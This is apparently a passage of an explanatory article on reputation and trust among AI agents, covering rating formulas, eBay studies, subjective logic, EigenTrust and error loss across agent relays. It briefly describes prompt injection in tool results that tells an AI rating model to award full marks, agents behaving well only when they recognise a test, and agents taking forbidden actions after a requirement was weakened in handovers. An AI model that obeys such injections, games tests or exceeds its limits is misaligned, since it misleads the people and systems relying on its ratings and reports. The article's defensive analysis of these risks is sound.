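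Neither helps when most of the raters are lying. Chard and colleagues added agents to their simulation that gave every other agent a 0. While these slanderers were a clear minority, Cairn wrongly flagged almost no honest agents. As the slanderers approached half of the group, it flagged nearly all of the honest agents.

### One record for each kind of task

A single score can also hide which job the agent is good at. The program that always reports the bridge open would have a beta score of 0.90 after 1,000 mornings. If the firm kept a separate record for the mornings when the bridge was closed, that record would have no good ratings and 100 bad ones, for a score of 0.01.

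eBay's feedback score combined different jobs in this way for years. It added the ratings a trader received as a buyer to those received as a seller, although selling gives far more opportunity to cheat. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, a study carried out with eBay's cooperation, found that about 65% of the traders in one of their datasets had done both. A trader could therefore build up a good score by paying for small purchases and then use it to sell something expensive.

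FIRE, another system that Nunes and colleagues describe, keeps a separate rating for each aspect of an agent's work, such as quality or timeliness. Cairn has seven such ratings, including accuracy, safety and cost. The firm could look at the accuracy rating when it needs to know whether a bridge is closed, and at the speed rating when the lorries are five minutes away.

An agent's popularity may be unrelated to the quality of its work. Chard and colleagues had an AI model grade three comments from each of 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The grades had almost no correlation with the agents' karma, the site's points system (r = 0.02, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). A second AI model mostly agreed with the grades, though two models can make the same mistakes.

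Splitting the record by topic leaves fewer ratings in each part. If the assistant has sent 40 reports about bridges, traffic lights, floods and parking, the firm may have only ten ratings for bridges, which leaves a lot of doubt. The firm could start the bridge score from the assistant's overall score instead of from 0.5, and give the bridge ratings more weight as they accumulate.

### What a written record adds

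The dispatcher can't tell from a score of 0.75 whether the assistant's mistakes were random or all happened in fog, but a written record can show this. Cairn lets raters add an explanation, the task they were doing and how the tool or source failed. Another agent can then describe its own task in ordinary language, find the tools and sources that others used for similar work, and read those raters' comments.

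The written reasons can also show that a bad score doesn't matter for the current job. If all of the assistant's failures were wrong street names in a city centre, the haulage firm might still rely on it for a bridge with only one name. The reasons also give an agent with a low score something specific to dispute, which a bare number does not.

Searching by description works less well for warnings. Chard and colleagues tested it on 218 tools and data sources by searching for the tasks that raters had recorded. The tool or source that the rater had used appeared in the first five results 65% of the time. Those with mostly bad ratings appeared only 34% of the time, because complaints tend to resemble a description of the task less closely than success stories do. An agent that searches for its task and finds no complaints should therefore not assume there are none.

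People often don't write reviews, partly because it takes effort. Cairn can instead use a small AI model that looks at each tool call and its result and writes the rating. But the result may contain a prompt injection aimed at that model, such as an instruction to award full marks. Under Cairn's guidelines, the model should give such content a 0, but this helps only if it recognises the attack. A hostile rater could also hide instructions in a review for other agents to read.

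People can judge providers well without seeing the full scores. Nunes and colleagues gave 30 participants either detailed scores or short written explanations of why one provider ranked above another. Participants judged the providers about equally well with either, even though the explanations contained less information. They still preferred the scores, which were shown in a table, while the explanations were blocks of text.

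### Scores from a rating agency

The firm might not want to collect ratings. Banks that lend to borrowers they have never met buy credit scores from agencies that gather payment records from many lenders. In *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification*, Hood (2026) proposes the same arrangement for AI agents and invites credit bureaus such as Experian and Equifax to take part.

In Hood's proposal, an issuer collects evidence about an agent's behaviour and turns it into a score from 0 to 1. New agents start between 0.4 and 0.6. The issuer signs the score together with the time it was calculated, and recipients decide how old a score they will accept. Hood recommends a limit of 24 hours for a request that only reads information and 30 seconds for a payment. The issuer can also publish separate scores for aspects such as identity checks and past behaviour.

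Each issuer uses its own formula and may keep it secret. Hood recommends publishing a description of the method, but doesn't require it. An issuer's score is therefore harder to check than Cairn's, which anyone with the full log of ratings and the formula could recalculate. The haulage firm also has to decide whether an issuer's 0.78 applies to road reports. A hacked or dishonest issuer could give any agent any score. Hood suggests comparing several independent issuers as one safeguard, although that would help less if they all bought the same data.

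The specification is an early internet draft that Hood submitted independently, and it is due to expire on 30 December 2026. It leaves the methods for scoring an agent's past behaviour and combining scores from several issuers to a later version.

### What ratings do among people

Reputation systems for AI agents have little history, but people have been rating one another on eBay since the 1990s. In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) ran an experiment to find out what a good record there was worth. One of them, John Swanson, a postcard dealer with a feedback score above 2,000 and a single negative rating, made up 200 pairs of similar lots of vintage postcards. A random draw decided which lot in each pair he would sell under his own name and which under one of seven new identities that offered the same service but began with no feedback.

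Swanson's established identity sold 63% of its lots, and the new identities sold 56%. Accounting for unsold lots, Resnick and colleagues estimated that buyers would pay the established seller 8.1% more, or about $1.23 on a typical lot. The 95% confidence interval ran from just below zero to about 18%, so the true premium could be much smaller or larger.

The public score may not explain the whole difference. Past customers made up 24% of the bidders on the established seller's lots, counting each bidder once per lot, and only 11% on the others. Resnick and colleagues couldn't rule out that the difference came partly or wholly from trust, meaning these customers' own good experiences, rather than from reputation.

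In a second experiment, Resnick and colleagues bought lots from some of the new identities and left one or two negative ratings. This had no measurable effect on later sales, although an experiment with only 35 pairs of lots could have missed a small one. Buyers had good reason to care about such ratings. In earlier eBay data on sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings, 0.7% of sales led to a complaint or a neutral rating if the seller had a clean record, and 2.5% if the seller already had one such rating. Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers looked only at the score beside the listing, which was the number of positive ratings minus the number of negative ones, so a complaint lowered it by the same amount as having one fewer positive rating.

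Even a careful buyer would have seen too few complaints, because many unhappy traders kept quiet. In *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, Dellarocas and Wood (2006) studied 51,062 rare-coin auctions. Buyers left feedback on 68% of the auctions, and 99% of that feedback was positive. Dellarocas and Wood estimated, from the pattern of who commented first and who stayed silent, that only 79% of buyers were satisfied. About 20% were mildly dissatisfied, and they were less likely to leave feedback than satisfied buyers.

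Some buyers were probably afraid of what the seller would write about them. Bolton and colleagues studied when sellers responded to feedback in about 700,000 sales from 2006 and 2007. Sellers who answered negative feedback with their own typically did so within a day, while those who responded to positive feedback took about three days. In most cases where only the buyer complained, the buyer had waited until the seller had left feedback, when it was safe to be honest.

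One remedy is to count the sales that received no rating. Digitopoly's *Fixing the Reputation Score at ebay* (2014) gives the example of two sellers who each have 99 positive ratings and one negative. Both look 99% positive, but the first made 120 sales and the second made 150, so 83% of the first seller's sales received a positive rating, compared with 66% of the second's. The method assumes that a missing rating usually means disappointment, which may be wrong for AI agents whose software doesn't send ratings.

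Another remedy is to hide each side's rating until both have submitted theirs, so that neither can retaliate. Bolton and colleagues tested this design and a second one, a separate set of ratings that only buyers could leave. eBay introduced the second design in 2007.

Removing the threat of retaliation doesn't necessarily make people candid. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020), in *Reputation Inflation*, studied an online labour market that kept ratings hidden until both sides had submitted them or the deadline had passed. Employers' average rating of workers still rose from 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of jobs rated five stars went from 33% to 85%. Some workers may have improved, so Filippas and colleagues compared the stars with the written comments and estimated that more than half of the rise came from employers lowering their standards. Employers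 who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

The platform also asked employers for a private rating that workers would not see. Of the employers who privately said they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28% had publicly given four stars or more. After ten months, the platform began showing future employers each worker's average private rating. Workers still couldn't tell who had given which rating, yet the private ratings started to rise too. Filippas and colleagues conclude that many employers didn't want to harm a worker's prospects. As high ratings become normal, a four-star rating hurts a worker more, so raters become reluctant to give even that.

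Inflated ratings can still be useful to a reader who knows what ratings are normal. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a model of rating behaviour to eBay data and found that 25 transactions were enough to tell good sellers from bad ones with more than 95% accuracy. But the normal range can be very narrow. Filippas and colleagues cite figures showing that the median eBay seller had 100% positive feedback and a seller with 98% was in the bottom tenth.

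## Trusting someone on another's word

The haulage firm has no ratings for the witness's assistant, but a bus company that uses the same bridge has received dozens of reports from the assistant. The firm's agent could ask the bus company whether the assistant is reliable. Until now the firm has trusted the bus company only to report road closures correctly. If the firm takes the bus company's advice about the assistant, it must also trust the bus company's judgement of other agents.

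### Being right and judging others

Researchers call trust in an agent's own work functional trust, and trust in its recommendations referral trust. In *Optimal Trust Network Analysis with Subjective Logic*, Jøsang and Bhuiyan give the example of Alice, who needs a car mechanic and asks Bob, who recommends David. Alice needs referral trust in Bob, who only makes the recommendation, and Bob has functional trust in David, who will repair the car. According to *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014), the last link in a valid chain of trust is functional trust and every earlier link is referral trust.

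Suppose the bus company's own closure reports have been right 98 times out of 100. That record suggests its drivers look at the road and report honestly, but it doesn't show that the company checks what other agents send it, or that it would notice if the assistant were only repeating the local radio. An accurate reporter may also recommend anyone who asks, out of politeness or for a fee. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an AI agent can be capable of a task without knowing enough to judge whether another agent is. They suggest that such an agent consult an outside verifier before handing the task on.

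The firm can measure referral trust by keeping a separate record of how the bus company's recommendations turn out. If eight of the ten agents the bus company recommended proved reliable, its beta score as a recommender would be 0.75, regardless of how accurate its own reports are. This record grows slowly because the firm needs many reports from a recommended agent before it can rate that recommendation.

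A recommendation can also lose its stated limits when it is repeated. Bergstra and Burgess (2006), in *Local and Global Trust Based on the Concept of Promises*, describe reputation as a rumour that can change each time somebody passes it on. One recipient could receive the bus company's full recommendation, "reliable about bridges in daylight", while another receives only "reliable".

The haulage firm may also end up trusting agents it never chose. Christianson and Harbison's *Why isn't trust transitive?* discusses how one party can effectively add to another's trust assumptions. If the bus company starts recommending agents on the advice of a cheap data supplier, the firm depends on that supplier too, perhaps without having heard of it. Christianson's *Living in an impossible world* (2013) calls this involuntary transitivity corrosive, because people lose control, and even knowledge, of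 the risks they are taking.

Professional recommenders can also fail. *Dynamics, robustness and fragility of trust* (2008) cites studies that found unreliable or malicious web merchants were more common among holders of certain trust certificates than among merchants without one. Careless issuers or conflicts of interest could explain this, but according to the paper, public trust networks would probably stay vulnerable even if issuers were perfectly diligent.

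### How accuracy falls with each hop

A relay can also get the report itself wrong. Suppose agents are relaying whether a bridge is open or closed, and each one passes the report on correctly with probability 0.9 and otherwise flips it. After two hops, the report is right 82% of the time. Both agents pass it on correctly 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), and both flip it, which restores the original, 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1).

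For longer chains, let A be the accuracy so far. After one more hop the accuracy is pA + (1 − p)(1 − A). Subtracting one half from this leaves (2p − 1)(A − ½), so each hop multiplies the report's advantage over a coin toss by 2p − 1. Starting from a correct report, the accuracy after n hops is:

accuracy = (1 + (2p − 1)ⁿ) / 2

With p at 0.9, five hops give (1 + 0.8⁵) / 2, or 66%, and ten hops give 55%. With p at 0.99, five hops give 95%, so a small improvement in each relay makes a long chain much more reliable.

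A dispatcher who thinks there is a 10% chance that a bridge is closed would raise that to 50% after hearing it is closed from a source that is right 90% of the time. If the report had instead passed through five such sources in turn, it would be only about twice as likely when the bridge is closed as when it is open, and would raise the estimate to 18%.

The formula slightly overstates accuracy because it counts a report as correct when one agent flips it and another flips it back. Two mistakes about a street name would rarely cancel out this way. The chance that all five agents pass on a name correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The formula also assumes that the agents' errors are independent and equally likely in both directions, but real relays distort some kinds of information more than others.

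If agents forward the report signed by the witness's own phone, this loss disappears, because no agent can flip the report unnoticed. Staab and Muller (2010) suggest spot checks as an alternative in *MITRA*, a general model of how trust systems handle information. The recipient asks some of the agents on the path whether they sent the message in the form in which it arrived.

### Several messages from one source

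Suppose the dispatcher starts with an even chance that the bridge is closed and hears from two independent sources, each right 80% of the time. Both report a closure. They would both be right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if the bridge were closed, and both wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 if it were open:

P(closed | two reports) = 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 94%

If both messages faithfully relay one witness who is right 80% of the time, the chance that they are right is still 80%. A dispatcher who treats them as independent reports expects to be wrong about once in 17 times but is actually wrong once in five. With five relays of the same witness, the same mistake gives a figure of 99.9% instead of 80%.

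Staab and Muller call this the correlated evidence problem, and it affects ratings as well as reports. If the bus company and a taxi firm both rate the assistant highly because of the same twenty reports, adding their ratings together counts each report twice. The haulage firm could avoid this by asking the raters for an identifier for each report and counting each identifier once. The raters would then have to share more than a score, which they may not want to do.

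### Subjective logic

Cairn publishes a confidence value beside each score to show how much evidence supports it. Subjective logic, which Jøsang describes in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, includes this information in the opinion itself. Each opinion has values for belief (b), disbelief (d) and uncertainty (u), which add up to 1. It also has a base rate (a), the probability to assume without evidence. The expected probability is b + a × u, so the base rate matters more when uncertainty is higher.

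Jøsang and Bhuiyan show how to turn a record of r good ratings and s bad ones into an opinion:

b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The assistant's record of 8 good reports and 2 bad ones gives a belief of 0.67, a disbelief of 0.17 and an uncertainty of 0.17. With a base rate of 0.5, the expected probability is 0.75, the same as the beta score. An agent with 50 good and 50 bad ratings has an uncertainty of 0.02, while an agent with no ratings has an uncertainty of 1. Both have an expected probability of 0.5, but the firm has much more reason to test the agent with no ratings.

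To use the bus company's opinion of the assistant, the firm discounts it by its own trust in the bus company as a recommender:

belief = (firm's belief in the company) × (company's belief in the assistant)

disbelief = (firm's belief in the company) × (company's disbelief in the assistant)

uncertainty = everything left over

Suppose the firm's opinion of the bus company is 0.8 belief, 0.1 disbelief and 0.1 uncertainty. Its opinion of the assistant is then 0.53 belief, 0.13 disbelief and 0.33 uncertainty, and the expected probability falls from 0.75 to 0.70. The firm's distrust of the bus company becomes uncertainty about the assistant, because the firm learns less from a bad recommender's praise but doesn't treat it as evidence that the assistant is bad.

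Jøsang and Bhuiyan give an example of three links in a row, each with a belief of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.1. Belief at the end of the chain is 0.9³, or 0.729, and uncertainty is 0.271. With a base rate of 0.5, the expected probability is 95% for each link and about 86% for the whole chain. The hop formula gives exactly the same accuracy for three hops at p = 0.95.

The two methods treat known liars differently. If an agent reversed every report, the recipient could reverse each one back and lose no information. Under the discounting rule, the recipient ignores the agent instead, which is safer because few liars lie every time.

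Independent opinions about the same agent can be fused, which amounts to adding up the ratings behind them. In another of Jøsang and Bhuiyan's examples, Alice hears about David through two separate friends. Each route alone gives her a belief of 0.81, and together they give 0.895. *PaTAS* (2025), a framework that applies subjective logic to neural networks, lists several ways to fuse opinions, and the choice depends on whether the sources are independent or correlated.

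The order of the steps also matters. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* notes that discounting doesn't distribute over fusing the way multiplication distributes over addition. Suppose two bus drivers each have a separate record of 8 good reports and 2 bad ones from the assistant. If the company adds the records together and the firm then discounts the total, the firm's uncertainty is 0.27. If the firm discounts each driver's record and then adds the results, its uncertainty is 0.20. The second method is overconfident because it treats the firm's doubts about one company as doubts about two unrelated companies, which would be unlikely to fail together.

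Real networks have many such overlaps. If one of Alice's friends also got some of his information from the other, a third route to David reuses links from the first two. Jøsang and Bhuiyan compared dropping the least certain route with splitting the evidence on the shared links among the routes. For the one set of values they tested, the best split assigned no evidence to the third route, so dropping that route lost no useful information.

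### EigenTrust: a score from everyone's ratings

Tracing routes becomes impractical when thousands of agents have rated one another. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) proposed a method for file-sharing networks that calculates a score for every agent at once. An agent scores highly if agents with high scores rate it well. Because the scores depend on one another, the calculation is repeated until they stabilize.

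Each agent i subtracts its number of bad dealings with agent j from its number of good ones, and replaces any negative result with zero. It then divides this result by the sum of its results for all agents. The outcome, cᵢⱼ, is the share of i's trust that goes to j. Because each agent's shares add up to 1, a dishonest agent can't boost an accomplice by claiming a million good dealings.

The algorithm then updates every agent's score t repeatedly:

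new tⱼ = (1 − a) × (c₁ⱼt₁ + c₂ⱼt₂ + … + cₙⱼtₙ) + a × pⱼ

The part in brackets adds up the trust that j receives, weighting each rater's share by that rater's current score. The p values divide the starting trust among a few pre-trusted agents, such as the network's founders, and are zero for everyone else. The constant a, between 0 and 1, sets the share of the total score that goes to the pre-trusted agents in each round. In matrix form, this is t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap.

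An example network consists of the haulage firm, the bus company and a courier. The firm's good dealings outnumber its bad ones by six with the bus company and by two with the courier, so their shares of its trust are 0.75 and 0.25. The bus company divides its trust equally between the other two, and the courier gives all of its trust to the firm. The firm is the only pre-trusted agent, and a is 0.2.

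At the start the firm has the entire score of 1. In the first round, the bus company receives 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60 and the courier receives 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20. Nobody else has a score to pass to the firm yet, so it gets only its allowance of 0.20. The scores swing back and forth before they settle:

| Round | Haulage firm | Bus company | Courier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
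| 2 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Settled | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.22 |

The result can also be pictured as a walker moving from agent to agent, choosing each step according to the current agent's shares. At every step, the walker also has a 20% chance of jumping back to a pre-trusted agent. An agent's score is the fraction of time the walker spends there.

The jumps matter when agents collude, for example if the bus company and the courier start rating only each other. Without the jumps, a walker who reached the pair would never leave, and the pair would end up with the whole score. With the jumps, the firm keeps 0.20, but the pair still holds 0.80 because the firm's good ratings keep sending the walker to them. If the firm withdraws those ratings, the pair's scores fall to zero. The pre-trusted agents must therefore be honest and careful about whom they rate well. Later algorithms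 limit how much trust can flow into such a group.

In simulations by Kamvar and colleagues, EigenTrust reduced the number of fake files even when up to 70% of the participants were colluding. In a network of 1,000 participants, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds. Several other agents calculate each agent's score, since an agent could falsify its own, and a majority vote resolves any disagreement.

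EigenTrust assumes that agents that provide honest files are also likely to rate others honestly. This is the same step from functional to referral trust that the bus company's record couldn't justify. An attacker could send accurate road reports for months to earn a high score, then use it to promote an accomplice.

The scores are also hard to compare against a fixed threshold. They add up to 1 across the network, so the average score is 0.33 among three agents and 0.001 among a thousand. As Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge, two agents with equal shares of a third agent's trust may both be excellent or both mediocre. And since negative results become zero, an agent with a terrible record gets the same share as a stranger. The dispatcher could use EigenTrust to choose whom to ask first, but would need something like the beta score to estimate how likely the answer is to be right.

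### Checking the checker

Agents also rely on one another's word when they delegate work. Suppose the firm's agent, A, hires a road-monitoring service, B, to inspect the bridge. B hires a drone operator, C, to photograph it. A has no contract with C and may not know that C exists, since B may prefer not to reveal its suppliers. A and C may also use incompatible monitoring systems.

Tomašev and colleagues propose an attestation scheme in which B monitors C's work and sends A a signed report on it, for instance that C completed the job with a quality score of 0.87. A monitors only how well B does this. An independent third party could certify B's monitoring process to give A a reason to trust B's checks.

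When the job is finished, A checks B's own work. A then uses a signed attestation from C, passed along by B, to check that B properly verified C's part. If C had hired another agent, D, then C would have checked D's work in the same way, and B would have checked that C did so properly. Each agent is responsible to the one that hired it for all the work further down the chain. If a false report costs the firm money, A can claim the loss from B, and B can try to recover it from C.

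A still can't tell whether anybody looked at the bridge. Suppose C never flew the drone and sent B last week's photograph. If B then glanced at it, entered 0.87 and signed, A would receive the same valid signatures as if both had done their jobs. The certificate for B's monitoring process shows that B has a sound procedure, but not that B followed it that morning. A also can't tell from the signatures whether the same person runs B and C, or whether C secretly gave the job to somebody else.

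A could ask B for the original photographs from a random sample of jobs. It could also order an inspection of a bridge whose condition it already knows, and see whether B catches C's mistakes. These tests would give A a record of B's checking, separate from its record of B's other work. But they cost money, and an agent that recognises a test can be careful only during tests. The threat of a claim for compensation also gives B a reason to check properly, as long as B can pay. One use of a bond is to make sure that it can.

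In a long chain, the person at the start can't reasonably audit every agent. Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept responsibility for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the person for renewed authority. This settles who is liable for a false report, but others may already have acted on it.

### People who vouch for people

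PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), an encryption program from the 1990s, lets people vouch for one another's keys. If Alice has checked that a key belongs to Bob, she can sign it, and people who trust Alice can then accept Bob's key without meeting him. The resulting network is called the web of trust. *Transitive trust and MLM* (Finney, 1996) contrasts it with the hierarchies of certificate issuers to which it is an alternative.

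Alice's signature on Bob's key shows only that she believes the key is his. *An Algebra for Assessing Trust in Authentication Chains* (Jøsang, 1999) separates trust that a key belongs to its named owner from trust in the owner's recommendations, and a chain of signed keys needs both. Bob's key may be genuine even if he signs any key a stranger sends him, so anyone who accepts keys on Bob's word also needs to know how carefully he checks them.

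Long chains in such a web suffer the same loss as chains of relays. *Trust transitivity in social networks*, which includes an analysis of the PGP web, finds that trust can spread across a large network only if some of the links carry absolute trust. Below a certain fraction, the average trust between pairs of people drops abruptly to zero. Absolute trust avoids this loss because it passes along a chain without discount, but this also lets a mistake by someone trusted absolutely pass along in full.

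The study also compares webs in which a few authorities receive the most trust with webs built around close communities. The authority-centred webs spread trust more efficiently and have higher average trust. They favour people who have few connections but whom an authority trusts directly. A newcomer may therefore gain more from the trust of one authority than from many friends, and so may an impostor who fools that authority.

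Open-source maintainers used to rely on the effort of writing a contribution to deter unqualified people, but AI tools now let anyone produce plausible, poor-quality code in minutes. In February 2026 the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released *Vouch*, a system that lets a project require that a trusted person vouch for newcomers before they can take part. Maintainers can also block people by denouncing them. Hashimoto describes the system as experimental and uses it for Ghostty, his terminal program.

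A project using Vouch keeps a plain text file of usernames, with a minus sign in front of those it has denounced. A check on any user returns "vouched", "denounced" or "unknown", which distinguishes strangers from known troublemakers. In a later release, Hashimoto added a second, optional file where projects can name the people who may vouch for others. This separates functional trust from referral trust, since someone who writes good code doesn't automatically gain that right.

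Projects can read one another's lists, and a person whom one project has accepted can automatically gain access to another. The second project trusts an imported vouch as much as one from its own maintainers. A careless maintainer in one project could therefore let a bad contributor into all the projects that import its list, and a maintainer with a grudge could shut a good contributor out of them. Maintainers still have to review the code, since a vouch applies to a person and an accepted contributor can start submitting code that an AI wrote and nobody read.

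Vouch leaves any consequences for a bad recommendation to each project, while other systems build in a penalty. Werthenbach and Pouwelse describe Trust by Association, an invitation-only network in which part of a member's reputation comes from the average reputation of the people they invited. If that part is 20%, a member whose own conduct earns 0.9 would drop to 0.74 if their only invitee fell to 0.1. The penalty is smaller for members who invite many people. If the member had also invited 49 people with reputations of 0.9, the same bad invitee would lower the member's reputation by less than 0.01.

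## What happens to a fact as agents pass it on

Tests on chains of AI agents show that losses depend less on the number of hops than on what each agent has to do with the report, whereas the hop formula gives every relay the same fixed chance of getting it wrong. An agent that only has to repeat a message can do so almost perfectly, including any lies in it. If the agent has to summarise the message or calculate with it, it may lose the details a recipient would need to check the message.

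### Copying twelve facts

Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, measured how well AI agents copy information. Each test began with a short handover note containing twelve invented facts about a software migration, a technical incident or a delivery operation, such as who owned a task and how many days were left. An agent read the note and reissued it in full to the next agent, which saw only that version. This continued for six hops. After each hop, a strong model answered twelve questions using only the latest message, and a program compared the answers with the original facts.

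Zeng ran the test with a strong model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, and a small one, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The agents wrote in one of five formats:

- ordinary prose
- prose with an instruction to keep every fact, name and number exactly
- a form with six fixed headings, such as people and quantities
- lines that each link a subject to one fact about it
- a list of labels and values

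With the strong model, at least 97.3% of the facts survived six hops in every format. Most of the loss came in the first rewrite. The list of labels and values lost 2.7% of the facts when the first agent turned the prose into a list, and almost nothing after that. If every hop had lost as much, only about 85% would have been left. Exact prose kept every fact, and its messages were 26% shorter than the fixed form's. When Zeng also had the agents work out which item was most urgent before passing the note on, the messages were 24% to 53% longer, but the share of surviving facts changed by less than two percentage points.

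The small model kept between 61% and 82% of the facts, depending on the format. After one hop it kept 96% in exact prose but only 80% in the fixed form, which was harder for it to fill in. Over the next five hops the prose lost 14.5 percentage points and the form lost 4.7, so they ended at about 82% and 75%. Zeng suggests that fixed headings help because they give each fact a definite place. At those rates the form would retain more facts than the prose after nine or ten hops, which is further than Zeng tested. A strong model could fill in the form and cheap models could pass it along, but Zeng didn't try this.

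Zeng then put an error into the small model's chains. After the third hop, a program replaced the name of a task's owner with a name that appeared nowhere else in the note, such as changing Felix Okafor to Hassan Petrov. Three more agents relayed the altered message, and another three relayed the unaltered one for comparison. The wrong name survived to the end in 83% to 100% of the chains, depending on the format, and the right name survived about as often in the unaltered chains. No agent could have corrected the error, because nothing else in the message pointed to the right name. The error didn't measurably damage the other eleven facts, although for ordinary prose the data can't rule out a loss of up to 13 percentage points.

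This is close to a best case for copying, since the notes came from templates and every agent had instructions to reissue everything. The two models differ in much more than size, so the experiment can't show how capable a relay needs to be. Zeng also didn't test whether the strong model would pass on a wrong name, though it would have had no more information to check the name against than the small one did.

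### Sharing only the important parts

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) gave their agents a looser instruction to share the important parts with the next agent. They started with a 195-word news story about a city's plan to renovate three libraries and followed 26 details through 100 relays by Gemini 3.0 Flash. They ran the chain 100 times. On average, fewer than nine details reached the end, and most of the losses came in the first 20 relays, as the story shrank toward its final length of about 50 words.

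The city's name survived in every chain, while percentages, quotations and hedges disappeared quickly. Half of the hedges were gone after one relay. In the original story, a councillor who opposed the plan argued that its budget was likely to increase. Without "argued" and "likely", an opponent's prediction reads as a fact. The witness's report changes in the same way when an agent leaves out "a user reports". Ghafouri and Ferrara asked a final agent to rewrite the story for a human reader, but the rewrite recovered almost none of the lost details because they were no longer in the message.

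A relayed message may also misrepresent how sure its source was. In a second test, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten texts about artificial sweeteners that made the same points at levels of confidence from extreme caution to absolute certainty. After 100 relays, they all sounded moderately confident, and the gap between the most and least assertive had shrunk from 4.8 points to 0.6 on a ten-point scale. People who read relayed texts found them more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer of the facts.

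A condition can lose its force even when every agent mentions it. Suppose the road authority says that no lorry may cross the bridge until an engineer has inspected it, and an agent summarizes this as "the bridge is open and an inspection is pending". The dispatcher could easily assume the inspection is routine. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested this with office tasks in which one agent had noticed that a required approval was missing. After several rounds of compression, 97.2% of the messages had weakened or lost the requirement, and the final agent took the forbidden action in 31.9% of cases.

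Sun and colleagues chose kinds of handover that seemed likely to weaken a requirement, so their figures don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. Agents seem to invent requirements less often than they weaken them. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) found restrictions with no basis in the record in 1.2% of one model's handover summaries and 2.4% of another's.

### How a wrong number disappears into prose

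Suppose a road sensor shows a 20-minute queue at the bridge, but the first agent writes 30. A second agent compares this with yesterday's queue of 20 minutes and reports that delays are up by 50%, although they haven't changed. A third writes that traffic at the bridge is getting much worse. Anyone with access to the sensor could have caught the first error. To catch the second, a checker would need to get the readings for both days and redo the calculation, and the third agent's report contains no number to look up.

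In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) studied a chain of four AI agents that produced financial reports. The Researcher copied figures from company filings, and the Analyst calculated changes and ratios from them. The Writer turned the results into a report of 300 to 500 words, and the Reviewer checked the report for internal consistency without seeing the filings. Singh and Pawar inserted 346 errors into the Researcher's figures for 140 reports, changing amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points.

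In one example, a cost of $63.1 billion becomes $71.2 billion. The Analyst uses the false figure to calculate an 8.3% rise, the Writer attributes the rise to supply chain disruption, and the Reviewer approves the report as sound.

Singh and Pawar looked for the errors after each stage in two ways. GPT-4o searched for suspicious claims without access to the correct figures, and a program compared the numbers with the correct ones:

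| Output checked | Errors found by GPT-4o | Errors found by the program |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% |

Almost all of the decline came from the Analyst's calculations and the Writer's prose. In the final reports, both methods missed 23.7% of the errors. Some of these may have been harmless, because a checker also misses an error when the Writer has left out the figure containing it.

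A better model detects more false figures, but it can't detect all of them by judging whether they look plausible. Singh and Pawar tested five models, and the best found 87% of the errors in the Researcher's output without access to the correct figures. Errors in percentages were easier to find than errors in dollar amounts because a large shift in a percentage often looks absurd, while a company's costs could plausibly be 15% higher than they are.

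### Where to put the checks

Singh and Pawar then placed the checking program at all three handoffs, where it marked each wrong number and gave the next agent the value to use instead. With these checks, 16.2% of the errors remained in the final report, compared with 58.4% with a single check after the Reviewer and 60.7% with no checks. With checks at every handoff, 68.6% of reports had no inserted errors, while 20.0% had none with a single check at the end.

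This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the checks at the handoffs came earlier and could also lead to corrections. The check at the end could flag an error, but no agent was left to correct it, so it couldn't lower the survival rate. In the detection test, the program still found 67.1% of the errors in the Reviewer's output, so sending the finished report back to the Writer might have removed many of them, but Singh and Pawar didn't test that.

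The three checks found 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the errors. Singh and Pawar take the last figure to mean that nearly 90% of errors are beyond recovery once they are part of the prose. But these are shares of all 346 errors, and the later checks had fewer left to find. Dividing by the share still present in the text gives a gentler decline:

| Handoff | Found, as a share of all errors | Still present in the text | Found, as a rough share of those present |
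|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher to Analyst | 75.4% | 96.8% | 78% |
| Analyst to Writer | 51.7% | 70.2% | 74% |
| Writer to Reviewer | 10.7% | 24.6% | 43% |

The second and third checks mostly found errors that the first had already caught. They raised the share of errors found from 75.4% to only 76.9%, leaving 23.1% undetected. If the three checks had missed errors independently, only 10.6% would have gone undetected (0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893). All three used the same program, which could miss a number that an agent had rounded or written in different units. Repeating a check therefore adds little if it misses the same kinds of errors each time.

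In 87 of 266 interventions, the next agent removed the wrong figure without adding the right one, which left a gap in the report. An evaluator that couldn't see the correct figures rated these reports 3.93 out of 5 for internal consistency, compared with 4.44 for reports with one check at the end.

The survival rates probably won't carry over to other systems. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were old models by late 2026, and Singh and Pawar didn't test small errors. The checking program also had the correct figures, which few recipients have. But checking a figure before an agent transforms it makes sense with any model, because the figure can't be looked up once it has become a vague sentence. The haulage firm should compare the 30-minute queue with the sensor before its second agent calculates anything.

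### One deceiver among five agents

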